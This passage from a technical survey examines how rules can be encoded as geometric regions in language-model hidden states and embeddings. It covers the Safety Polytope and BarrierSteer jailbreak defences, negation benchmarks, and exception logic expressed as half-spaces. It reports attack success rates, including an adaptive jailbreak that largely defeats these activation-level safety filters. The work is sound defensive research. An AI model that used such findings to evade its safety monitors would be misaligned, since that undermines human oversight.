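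*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. This matters for choosing a method. If we stretch or shear the space of final hidden states and adjust the token vectors to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same. Any two classes that a half-space could separate remain separable, and linear discriminant analysis gives the same classifications. But angles and distances change, so the plain mean difference may classify some texts differently.

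Some concepts need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that models represent the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to calculate with days. In the plane of that circle, a half-space can pick out any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, but not just Monday and Thursday. A rule that bans appointments on those two days would need a polytope with two facets around the permitted days.

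Points between the days of the week on the circle may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a hidden state steadily around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They then looked for texts that might produce hidden states between the days. Adding a clock time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, but neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. A designer who fits a smooth region through known cases, or moves a hidden state across it, may therefore be relying on points that no ordinary text produces.

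### The Safety Polytope

Chen and colleagues call their polytope around permitted texts the Safety Polytope. The idea comes from constrained Markov decision processes, which model an agent that seeks reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within a limit. For a chatbot, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a cost might count statements that break a rule.

Chen and colleagues build on an earlier result about learning such constraints from safe behaviour. Suppose each cost is a linear function of some features, and two behaviours have average features $f_1$ and $f_2$. If $w\cdot f_1\le b$ and $w\cdot f_2\le b$, the same inequality holds for every weighted average of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Every mixture of known safe behaviours is therefore safe, and the average features of these mixtures form a polytope.

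That result concerns average features over everything an agent does, whereas the Safety Polytope checks the hidden state of one text. A point halfway between the hidden states of two permitted texts may not belong to any text, or may belong to a forbidden one. The theory therefore gives a reason to try a polytope but doesn't prove that it's the right shape for hidden states.

The system first passes the hidden state $h$ through a "concept encoder", which applies a linear map to produce 16,384 features and then sets negative values to zero. Training encourages the encoder to keep most features at zero. The facets are flat in this feature space, but in the space of hidden states they bend wherever a feature switches on or off, so the region there may not be a polytope or even convex.

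Let $z_i$ be the features of text $i$, and let facet $k$ require $w_k\cdot z\le b_k$. Apart from terms that keep the features sparse and the weights small, training minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\sum_{k}\big[m+w_k\cdot z_i-b_k\big]_+ +\sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}\big[m-w_{k(i)}\cdot z_i+b_{k(i)}\big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $m$ is a margin. A safe text must lie inside every facet by at least $m$. An unsafe text only has to lie outside one facet, $k(i)$, by at least $m$. With $m=1$, a safe text that is inside a facet by 3 adds nothing to the loss, but one that is inside by only 0.4 adds 0.6.

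The training procedure starts by assigning each unsafe text to the facet it violates most. If too many texts share the same few facets, the procedure randomly moves some to other facets they also violate.

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues collected hidden states at layer 20 while each model answered jailbreak attempts. They gave every token the label of its whole response. In a forbidden reply about metformin, even the opening "The" would count as forbidden. That token's hidden state already depends on the user's request, so a region trained this way might end up detecting the attack instead of the violation.

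### Steering a hidden state back inside

The polytope can also change what the model writes. When a token's hidden state $h$ lies outside, the system looks for the nearest state inside:

$$\min_{h'}\ \|h-h'\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k\cdot z(h')\le b_k\ \text{ for all }k$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The model then finishes computing the token from $h'$. In practice, the software takes 100 small optimisation steps that penalise violations, so the new state may still be slightly outside the region.

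Chen and colleagues trained on the three most effective attacks against each model and tested on nine. They compared the polytope with a plain neural network of similar size, trained as a safety classifier and used for steering in the same way. The success rates below are averages over the nine attacks.

| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 12.92% | 55.77% | 27.57% |
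| Attack success, polytope | 0.26% | 3.25% | 11.81% |
| Attack success, plain network | 5.06% | 40.55% | 16.38% |
| Classification accuracy, polytope | 91.24% | 90.82% | 83.96% |
| Classification accuracy, plain network | 97.28% | 92.90% | 87.56% |

Nearly all of the remaining 11.81% for Qwen2 comes from one attack, which adapts to its target and still succeeded every time. The other eight succeeded less than 1.5% of the time.

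Another version of the defence writes "Sorry" whenever the hidden state is outside the polytope, which helps to separate errors in the region from errors in steering. On Qwen2, the adaptive attack still succeeded 90% of the time against this version, so the polytope usually failed to exclude the attack's hidden states. On Ministral, the attack never succeeded against this version but succeeded 14% of the time against steering, so the polytope excluded hidden states from attacks that steering failed to stop.

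The "Sorry" version also shows how often the region flags harmless text. It reduced Ministral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while steering left the score at 63.3%. The region must have flagged a large share of ordinary exam questions, but steering changed the hidden states too little to affect most answers. So a good score after steering is weak evidence that the region rarely flags harmless text.

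Chen and colleagues attribute the plain network's weaker defence to its lack of an explicit geometric model. A classifier only has to be right where the data lie, whereas steering also depends on how the score changes between and beyond those points. But the polytope's shape can't be the whole explanation, because average attack success on Ministral rose from 1.7% to 51.5% when the researchers removed the concept encoder and put flat facets directly on the model's hidden states.

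Steering also made some outputs incoherent, especially Ministral's replies to attacks. Scoring replies only for harm counts nonsense as a successful defence, so the attack success rates don't show how often the model gave a sensible refusal. The steered models still wrote coherently in ordinary conversations.

### What the facets stand for

More facets improve the defence up to a point. In a test with seven attacks, the average success rate against Llama2 fell below 0.1% with 20 facets, and the defence of the other two models kept improving up to about 30. The number of facets matters less for classification. On BeaverTails, a collection of labelled answers in 14 categories of harm, a single facet classified 81.2% of the pooled data correctly for Llama2, compared with 82.2% for the full polytope and 83.9% for a plain network.

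Many facets hardly ever activate on violations in the training data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the loss makes poor use of them. The target for spreading unsafe texts across facets is also easy to meet, because an even spread over about $\sqrt{K}$ of the $K$ facets is enough, which is only five or six when there are 30.

Uehara and colleagues found a different kind of waste, with extra facets duplicating existing ones in some categories. They trained a separate polytope for each category and replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state with a few active features and can reconstruct the state from them. Two facets then worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. This doesn't show that two facets are better than one, because the clustering score used to choose the number isn't defined for a single cluster. On the smaller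 Qwen2-1.5B, the approach was less accurate, averaging 86.8% compared with 88.4% for randomly initialised facets at their best number.

Chen and colleagues did not specify in advance what each facet of the polytope should mean. They looked for meanings afterwards by measuring how much information each facet's violations give about the BeaverTails categories. With the concept encoder, strong associations were more often limited to a single category. But they rescaled the scores for each category so that its strongest facet scored 1, which hides how strong the association is. Among texts about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to bullying and another to kidnapping.

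These are subjects, not rules. A facet that reacts to kidnapping could match a ban on planning one, a ban on mentioning one, or neither. The labels don't determine which, because the loss only requires an unsafe text to violate at least one facet, no matter which. If the labels came from the dose rule, one facet might respond to drug names followed by numbers, so an auditor couldn't assume that any facet corresponded to "states a dose" or "prescription drug".

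### Curved boundaries and barrier functions

If flat facets are too simple, a designer can use curved boundaries. Uehara and colleagues tried cones, which flag every state within a learned angle of an axis. In ordinary training, the angle tended to grow to 90 degrees, which turns the cone into a half-space. Training the axis before the angle prevented this. The best cones then averaged 96.7% accuracy on Qwen3.5-9B, about the same as the polytopes.

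Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, go further and make each constraint a neural network. Such a network $b_k(h)$ should be at least zero on safe states, and at least one of the networks should be negative on each unsafe state. The system combines them into one function:

$$B(h)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}$$

$B$ never exceeds the lowest $b_k$, so $B\ge 0$ guarantees that every constraint holds. With $\kappa=10$ and two constraints whose values are 0.5 and 0.2, $B$ is 0.195.

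$B$ then acts as a control barrier function, a tool from control theory for keeping a moving system, such as a robot, within a safe set. BarrierSteer treats the change in hidden state from one token to the next, $v=h_t-h_{t-1}$, as a velocity. When a constraint fails, it looks for the smallest change to $v$ that satisfies

$$\nabla B\cdot v+\alpha B\ge 0$$

where $\nabla B$ is the direction in which $B$ rises fastest and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $v$ doesn't already satisfy the condition, the solution adds a multiple of $\nabla B$:

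$$v^*=v+\frac{-\alpha B-\nabla B\cdot v}{\|\nabla B\|^2}\,\nabla B$$

The steered state is $h_{t-1}+v^*$. Using one formula instead of the Safety Polytope's repeated optimisation reduces the time for each steered token from 191 to 2.4 milliseconds.

Tran and colleagues tested both methods on harmful behaviours that were absent from training, a stricter test than Chen and colleagues' split of attack strings. Attack success against Llama2-7B was 6.06% with no defence, 6.88% with the Safety Polytope and 1.28% with BarrierSteer. For Ministral-8B, the figures were 51.19%, 23.91% and 0.83%. BarrierSteer was much weaker against an adaptive attack, which succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2-1.5B, both methods also lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 24.9% to about 13%.

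Curved constraints seem to work better than flat ones. When Tran and colleagues trained a separate curved constraint for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2-1.5B fell from 22.8% to 0.86%, compared with 2.89% for flat constraints.

The combined figure may partly reflect stronger steering, because this experiment used $\kappa=0.01$. When 14 constraints have the same value, $B$ is 264 below it, so even a state that satisfies them all by a wide margin can have a very negative $B$. The formula then produces a large correction once any constraint fails. At $\kappa=50$, the harmful share was 7.6%. The experiment measured only harmfulness, but in a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71% to 44%.

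It is also unclear what each individual constraint learned. The constraint trained only on copyright cases reduced harmful replies across all 14 categories to 5.7%. Either it learned something much broader than copyright, or the steering disrupts harmful replies in general. The labels are also broad, since they came from a classifier that judges whether a response is harmful. The same classifier scored the results, so the rule being encoded is effectively that classifier's judgement.

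BarrierSteer's theorem guarantees that if a hidden state is inside the learned region, where $B\ge 0$, the correction keeps it there. If the state is outside, the correction shrinks the violation to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous size. With $\alpha=0.01$, the setting for Qwen2-1.5B, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per step, so the corrected state can still be well outside the region. Both guarantees assume that a straight-line approximation describes the movement from one token's hidden state to the next. This is a strong assumption, since neighbouring tokens can have very different hidden states.

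The theorem applies only to the learned region at one layer, not to the rule or the finished text. Tran and colleagues say it does not guarantee safe text in the worst case, because training data are finite and later layers can still turn an apparently safe state into unsafe words. Suppose a barrier for the dose rule had learned to avoid "mg". A reply recommending "half a gram" of metformin could then break the rule while staying inside the region at every token, and the theorem would still hold.

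## Testing negation

A reply that gives metformin's usual dose breaks the dose rule, but one that only says a figure is not the usual dose doesn't. The two replies can differ by just the word "not", so a boundary based only on drug names and numbers puts both on the same side. Pairs like this show whether a region depends on what a text asserts or only on what it mentions.

### Building the test

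Minimal pairs aren't enough by themselves, because a boundary can pass them by learning the word "not". The test also needs forbidden texts that contain "not" and permitted ones that don't:

| | States the dose (forbidden) | Doesn't state it (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | "The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day." | "Metformin is often the first drug for type 2 diabetes." |
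| With "not" | "The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day, not once." | "The usual starting dose of metformin is not 500 mg twice a day." |

A boundary that permits any reply containing "not" classifies the top-left and bottom-right cells correctly, but it also permits the bottom-left reply, which clearly violates the rule.

Software can write many of the negations. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes a tool that parses a sentence, finds its main verb and adds or removes a negation there, turning "I enjoyed it so much" into "I did not enjoy it so much". The tool handles only negation attached to a verb. Truong and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to write four kinds of negation. For the dose rule, these might be verbal ("is not 500 mg"), absolute ("nobody starts on 500 mg"), affixal ("500 mg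 is incorrect") and lexical ("500 mg is a myth").

People need to check negations written by language models. One of GPT-3.5's sample sentences, "The non-flying plane is not in the clouds and blue sky", contains two negations where the prompt asked for one. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite documents to support the opposite of a claim. Two people reviewed 120 rewrites that an automatic judge had approved. One judged that 88% of them no longer supported the original claim, and the other put the figure at only 58%.

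Two measures are useful for each fitted region. Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the region classifies both texts correctly. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the forbidden text scores higher than the permitted one, whatever the threshold. Suppose the forbidden and permitted versions of a metformin reply score 2.0 and 1.6, and those of a reply about lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, score 1.3 and 0.9. Both pairs rank correctly, but no single threshold classifies both pairs correctly. A threshold between 1.6 and 2.0 passes both lisinopril replies, and a threshold between 0.9 and 1.3 flags both metformin replies. Ranking accuracy is an upper limit on pair accuracy, because a threshold can only separate a pair that ranks correctly. A large gap between the two measures means that the choice of drug moves the score more than the negation does.

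All versions of a text should go in the same set, either training or test. The test set should also include drugs and negation words that are absent from the training set.

### Why the two versions end up close together

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for placing a question near a passage that answers it, and a denial is usually about the right subject. The tests that developers use to compare encoders also favour subject matter. Cao points out that one standard test of sentence similarity uses human ratings on a scale defined mainly by topic. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, a rating of 0.2 means that two texts share a topic but are not equivalent, and 0.6 means that they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, which describes a sentence and its negation quite well.

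Encoders place a sentence's negation about as close to it as a sentence whose similarity people rate at 0.6 to 0.8. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, automatically negated the first sentence of each, and checked whether eight encoders put that sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence. The negation was closer in 99% of cases for pairs rated between 0 and 0.2, 52% for pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, and 23% for pairs rated above 0.8, which are close paraphrases.

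These comparisons are more informative than raw similarities. Some encoders gave similarities above 0.6 even to pairs that people considered unrelated, so a cosine of 0.94 between a sentence and its negation means little without the same encoder's scores for paraphrases and unrelated texts.

### Benchmark scores

NevIR, which Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme introduced in 2023, was the first large test of negation in neural search. Each item has two nearly identical documents that differ in a negation, and two queries, one matching each document. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the systems first tested scored below that because they often ranked the same document first for both queries.

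The scores below come from *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), except the BGE-Large score, which comes from *NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026).

| System | How it compares texts | Items correct |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared keywords | 2.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | One vector per text | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One vector per text | 22.6% |
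| BGE-Large | One vector per text | 25.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector per text | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reads query and document together | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reads query and document together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | Language model ranks both documents | 77.3% |

Only the systems with one vector per text are relevant to encoding rules as regions, because the others produce no vector for a document by itself. The language models' scores depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 scored 29.7% when van den Elsen and colleagues asked it to rank a list, while the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 74.0% when Truong and colleagues asked it which of two documents was more relevant.

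*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest NevIR results. An ordinary search that combined embeddings with keywords got 10.8% of the items right. Reranking its results with a model that reads query and document together raised the score to 43.4%, and reranking them with the language model Qwen3-14B raised it to 59.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the search had to find the documents first.

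A perfect score may not be a sensible target. Bian and colleagues had 76 of the queries reviewed, and 23 ended in a tie or an unresolved judgement. Of the 52 clear preferences they could compare with the official labels, five disagreed. Testers who build pairs for a written rule should expect similar noise and measure it before attributing errors to the encoder.

Abrishamchian and colleagues ran a test closer to everyday search. They added the rewritten documents to six existing collections and measured how many distinct claims, original and negated, the top 20 results covered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of two embedding-based systems fell by an average of 0.140 and 0.146, compared with 0.083 for BM25, a standard keyword formula. The embedding systems started with higher scores, but their relative drops were also larger (22% and 25%, against 17%). Some of the drop is unrelated to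 negation, because the top 20 results had to cover nearly twice as many claims.

They also compared the scores of each original document and its rewritten version. When the rewrite changed less than 2% of the characters, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. The embedding systems did so in 58% and 56%, and gave the two versions almost the same score. The search topics don't specify which version the user wants, so a higher score for the original shows only that BM25 responds to the edit, probably because the edit removes words that the query contains. On NevIR, where the system has to choose the right version, keyword search came last.

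The same caution applies to a result from medicine. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, looked for abstracts that contradict a medical claim. Embedding-based methods almost never ranked one near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023 (1 would mean that a contradiction always came first). A pipeline that began with keyword search scored 0.750. But it then kept only sentences with explicit negation words and passed them to a model trained to recognise contradictions, so its higher score may not be due to keyword search alone.

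Instructing an encoder to retrieve arguments for or against a position doesn't solve the problem either. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tested encoders with such instructions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best overall, still had a stance error rate of 39.7%, and a reranker reduced this only to 38.5%.

### Close together but separable

Nearly all of these scores for encoders come from comparing two vectors by cosine similarity. They don't show that the vectors lack information about negation. In a space with three dimensions, suppose the first coordinate represents the subject, the second whether the text asserts or denies the dose, and the third its style:

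- The reply is $a=(0.95,\ 0.31,\ 0)$.
- Its negation is $n=(0.95,\ -0.31,\ 0)$.
- A paraphrase is $p=(0.70,\ 0.31,\ 0.64)$.

All three vectors have a length of about 1. The similarity between $a$ and $n$ is about $0.95^2-0.31^2$, or 0.81, while the similarity between $a$ and $p$ is about 0.76. The negation is closer to the reply than the paraphrase is, so any similarity threshold that includes the paraphrase also includes the negation. But the half-space $x_2>0$ contains the reply and the paraphrase and excludes the negation, with a margin of 0.31.

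The similarity threshold is also a half-space, with $w=a$, but it fails because $a$ points mostly along the subject direction. The shared subject contributes 0.90 to the similarity between $a$ and $n$, and the negation can change the total by only about 0.2. A fitted boundary can instead put all its weight on the second coordinate.

Real encoders leave less room than this. The margin of a flat boundary between two points, meaning its distance from the nearer one, can be at most half the distance between them. In Cao's polar bear example, a headline and its negation had a similarity of 0.94, which limits the margin to 0.17. A paraphrase's embedding can still be much further than that from the original's without crossing the boundary, provided the shift is mostly in directions other than toward the boundary.

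The toy case also assumes that negation shifts every text along the same axis. If it shifted metformin replies along one axis and lisinopril replies along another, a boundary fitted to metformin replies might misclassify lisinopril replies. An engineer can test this assumption by subtracting each text's vector from the vector of its negation and comparing the directions of the differences.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, ran this check on CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. For many objects, they measured the difference between the embeddings of "X" and "not X". These differences had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with one another, so "not" adds a fairly consistent direction. That direction also tends to favor images without the object, ranking them above images with it 70% of the time.

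Ordinary similarity search makes almost no use of this direction. For the query "a X", CLIP ranked an image with the object above one without it 88% of the time. The query "no X" should have reversed the order, but it produced nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.94), and images without the object ranked higher only 11% of the time.

To find out why, Alshehri and colleagues split each text vector into a part that the object's own vector explains and a remainder, and multiplied the remainder by increasingly large factors. The share of correct orderings rose from 12% to about 66%, close to the 68% that the remainder achieved alone. So the information was in the vector but was too weak to affect the ranking, and amplifying it gave only moderate accuracy.

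Their best solution leaves negation out of the vector. The software measures how strongly an image matches "X" and reverses the ranking, which gives 88.7% accuracy, about the same as for recognising the object. This works for a negation in the rule, such as "no doses", because whoever writes the software knows it's there, but it doesn't help with a negation in the text under review. To reverse the verdict on "is not 500 mg", the software would first have to detect the negation.

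Text encoders show a similar gap between what they contain and what similarity search uses. Vexler and colleagues improved scores on NevIR without retraining anything. For a negated query $q_2$ with an affirmative version $q_1$, they replaced the similarity $s(q_2,d)$ to a document $d$ with

$$2\,s(q_2,d)-s(q_1,d)$$

For dot products, this amounts to searching with $2q_2-q_1$, a point beyond the negated query on the line from the affirmative one, which exaggerates whatever the negation changed. The score rose from 25.6% to 50.8% for BGE-Large and from 19.1% to 43.8% for another encoder, E5. The method requires knowing which query is negated and what its affirmative version is, information that a filter checking arbitrary replies would not have.

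### Predicting where a negation lands

It might seem natural to represent the negation of a text by reversing its vector. Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites*, compared this with a learned map. They needed vectors for Reddit comments that disagreed with a post, and estimated them from the post's own vector $h(S)$:

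$$h(\neg S)\approx A\,h(S)+b$$

They fitted the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ to pairs of contradictory sentences. On held-out pairs, the predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.79 with the contradictions' actual vectors. Reversing the original vector gave −0.12. The vectors of a text and its contradiction therefore don't point in opposite directions, but a linear map with an offset can predict much of the relation between them.

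This result is weaker evidence about the word "not" than it appears. Reversing a vector only changes the sign of its cosines, so the original vectors must have had an average cosine of 0.12 with their contradictions. These pairs were much further apart than the near-duplicates in Cao's tests. They came from a collection of sentences that people had labelled as following from or contradicting a caption, where a contradiction can describe a different scene instead of adding "not".

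The map doesn't provide a boundary either. Bayiz and colleagues used every pair in both directions, so each sentence served as the negation of the other and neither belongs to a "negated" side of the space. A filter would still need labelled examples to learn which side the rule forbids.

### Repairs and their costs

Before changing the encoder, it makes sense to fit a half-space to its existing vectors and test it on held-out pairs. If that works, a poor NevIR score doesn't matter for the rule. If it fails, there are several ways to make negation more prominent:

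| Repair | Measure | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting coordinates (Cao) | Paraphrase closer than negation | 77.3% | 81.9% | Correlation with human similarity ratings falls from 86.6 to 85.7 |
| Amplifying the score difference (Vexler and colleagues) | NevIR, BGE-Large | 25.6% | 50.8% | Needs the affirmative version of each query |
| Retraining on verbal negation (Anschütz and colleagues) | NevIR | 8.1% | 18.1% | Retrieval score falls from 43.1 to 36.1 |
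| Retraining on varied negation and hedging (Truong and colleagues) | NevIR | 8.1% | 40.6% | Retrieval score falls from 43.1 to 35.8 |
| Training on NevIR itself (van den Elsen and colleagues) | NevIR | 11.1% | 50.1% | Reciprocal rank on ordinary search falls to 0.06 |

Cao's reweighting is a lightweight adapter that gives each coordinate $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{\alpha\bar v_k}$. Here $\bar v_k$ is how much more the coordinate adds, on average, to the similarity of paraphrases than to that of negations, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The software applies these weights only in tasks that depend on negation and uses the original vectors for everything else. Because the method can only stretch or shrink individual coordinates, it may miss a direction that combines many of them. A fitted half-space doesn't have this restriction, so it may detect negation well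 even if reweighting helps only a little.

Retraining changes more, and variety in the training data matters. Retraining raised the score of Anschütz and colleagues' model from 0.14 to 0.65 on one test of sensitivity to added negations. But when Truong and colleagues tested the model on ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries such as "what other films besides this one", it got 46.8% right, below both the 50% expected from guessing and the 69.3% of the encoder it was based on. Their own model, trained on all four kinds of negation, got 73.1%. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) also argues that the kind of negation in the training data matters, and favours affixal forms such as "un-" and "in-".

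Truong and colleagues also trained the encoder to keep a sentence close to a hedged version of itself, such as one with "probably". This suits the dose rule, since "the dose is probably 500 mg" still reveals the dose. When they left out the hedged sentences, the NevIR score dropped from 40.6% to 35.7%. On a smaller set of general tests, the retrieval score was 48.5 for the original encoder, 34.6 after training with the hedged sentences, and 30.9 after training without them.

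Part of the drop in ordinary search performance comes from training for too long. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the stopping point by ordinary search performance as well as NevIR, the NevIR score stayed at 48.9% and the reciprocal rank rose from 0.06 to 0.20. But for encoders with one vector per text, training on either NevIR or ExcluIR didn't improve results on the other. A high score on one set of negations therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder will handle the wording that a rule's users choose.

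Training on minimal pairs alone also doesn't constrain how a model treats other texts. Bian and colleagues trained a ranker only on the two documents in each NevIR item. It picked the right one for 56.6% of queries, compared with 52.3% for the original search, but the right document's average position fell from 4th to 92nd because unrelated documents moved ahead of it. A region trained only on sentences about doses could similarly start flagging recipes, so the training set also needs ordinary permitted texts.

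A filter doesn't do retrieval, so a retrained encoder with a poorer retrieval score may be suitable if it can still detect the rule's subject. One option is to detect prescription drugs with the original encoder and denials with the retrained one, then combine the results in code. This requires running two encoders, but it avoids refitting the boundaries for the drug's prescription status, which would be unreliable with the retrained encoder because retraining moves every vector.

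### Scope and double negation

A region may detect that a text contains a negation without detecting what is negated. For example, "The dose of metformin, not the antacid, is 500 mg" and "The dose of the antacid, not metformin, is 500 mg" contain the same words, but only the first states the dose of a prescription drug.

The best direct evidence on scope comes from encoders that match text with sounds. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) moved a negation from one sound to another in the same query and found that the two versions had a similarity of 0.70 in the encoder CLAP and 0.90 in WAVE-7B. In CLAP, replacing one of the sounds with a different one lowered the similarity further, to 0.58. These encoders preserve which sounds a query mentions better than which one it excludes. A boundary might still separate the two versions, for the reason the toy case illustrates, and the result may not carry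 over to encoders trained only on text. Either way, a test should include pairs that differ only in which item is negated.

"Neither … nor" queries caused a different failure in Alshehri and colleagues' experiments. The remainder of the text vector ranked images correctly only 17% of the time, and amplifying the remainder left the ranking inverted. A score that far below 50% is still informative, because reversing the ranking would make it correct 83% of the time. But the software would have to recognise "neither … nor" first, because "not" by itself needs no reversal.

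Double negation tests whether an encoder treats "not" as a shift or a reflection. In the toy case, "not" lowers the second coordinate from 0.31 to −0.31. Adding a fixed vector and changing the coordinate's sign would both do this, so single negations can't distinguish them. "It's not true that the dose isn't 500 mg" states the dose, so its second coordinate should return to 0.31. Changing the sign again would return it there, but adding the vector again would lower it to −0.93, further into the permitted side. Bayiz and colleagues note that an ideal negation map would be its own inverse, since negating twice restores the original meaning, but they didn't require this of their map because sentence vectors aren't ideal.

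Cao tested a related case with SemAntoNeg, a benchmark in which a negation and an antonym can cancel out, so that "not open" means the same as "closed". The encoder has to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing scores 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%, and the best of three larger ones built on language models reached 82%. The other two scored 55% and 59%, no better than the smaller encoders' average.

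Weights that Cao had fitted to simple negations raised the eight encoders' average by only 2.4 points, while weights fitted to 200 examples from SemAntoNeg raised it by 14.5. The vectors therefore contained usable information about these combinations, but most of it wasn't in the coordinates emphasized by the weights for simple negation. A region for the dose rule needs training examples of both simple negations and these combinations. SemAntoNeg doesn't cover sentences with two explicit negations, like the one about 500 mg, so those need a separate test.

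### Negation in hidden states

Hidden states show the same gap between what a model represents and what it uses. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and affirmative versions of them. The models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation moved their preference in the right direction in over 95% of cases, but often not far enough.

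The researchers traced the errors to attention components in the middle and later layers. These components promote words associated with the named concept whether or not the prompt negates it. Switching off the attention components from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%.

They also looked for the negation in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token of the negated phrase ("amphibian" in the example), they compressed the hidden state to two dimensions and fitted a straight line to separate affirmative from negated prompts. By layer 4 of 32, the line separated held-out prompts almost perfectly. A probe can therefore detect a negation that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

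This task is easier than judging a reply. The prompts followed four templates with explicit cues such as "not", so searching for those words would have worked as well. The finding is useful because it shows that early layers copy information about "not" to the phrase it applies to. A probe might use this to distinguish "metformin, not the antacid" from "the antacid, not metformin", but Zhou and colleagues didn't test prompts in which the negation applied to something else. Averaging over every token of a reply could also dilute a signal that is strongest at one token.

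Newer models still often ignore negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent open and closed models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases when the prompt was negated. For example, they answered "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. A designer who uses a language model to label training texts should therefore check its labels on negated texts, because labeling errors may distort the region.

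Word order matters for probes as well, because a hidden state can't reflect text that comes later. In "The usual dose is not 500 mg", the negation comes before the figure and can affect the hidden state there. In "500 mg twice a day is what people often assume, but it's wrong", the negation comes after the figure, so it can't. A probe that checks each token as the model writes may flag the figure before the model has written the denial, whereas one that runs at the end of the reply can use both. The test set needs examples of each order, and the tester should run the probe on them at the point in the reply where the filter will make its decision.

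## Testing exceptions and conditions

An exception reverses a rule's verdict when some further fact holds. The dose rule makes an exception for verified clinicians, and a hospital might add that this exception lapses when the patient is a minor. To encode such a rule, a region needs a shape that combines these facts correctly, but the bigger problem is getting vectors that contain the facts.

### One half-space for a chain of exceptions

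Let $D$ be 1 if the reply states a prescription dose and 0 if it doesn't. Let $C$ do the same for "the user is a verified clinician" and $M$ for "the patient is a minor". With these facts as coordinates, a single half-space contains exactly the forbidden cases:

$$2D-C+M>1.5$$

| $D$ | $C$ | $M$ | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Permitted |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Permitted |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Permitted |
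| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Permitted |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Forbidden |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Forbidden |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Permitted |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Forbidden |

The same approach works for a chain of "unless" clauses of any length, because such a chain is a decision list. Podolskii and Proskurin (2022), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists*, define this as an ordered list of tests, each of which checks one fact and has a verdict attached. The first test that succeeds decides the case, and a default verdict applies if none does. The dose rule becomes:

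1. If the reply states no dose, permit it.
2. If the patient is a minor, forbid it.
3. If the user is a verified clinician, permit it.
4. Otherwise, forbid it.

We can turn a list of tests into a half-space by giving each test a weight larger than all the later weights combined, such as 8, 4 and 2, with 1 for the default. Weights are positive for "forbid" and negative for "permit". When we add the default and the weights of the successful tests, the first successful test outweighs everything after it, so the sign of the total gives the verdict. If a reply gives a clinician a dose for a minor, the total is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, so the reply is forbidden.

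Smaller weights often work, as 2, 1 and 1 do for the dose rule, but they still grow quickly if each clause reverses the one before. Suppose the hospital adds that in an emergency ($E$), clinicians may get doses for minors after all. The half-space becomes

$$3D-2C+M-E>1.5$$

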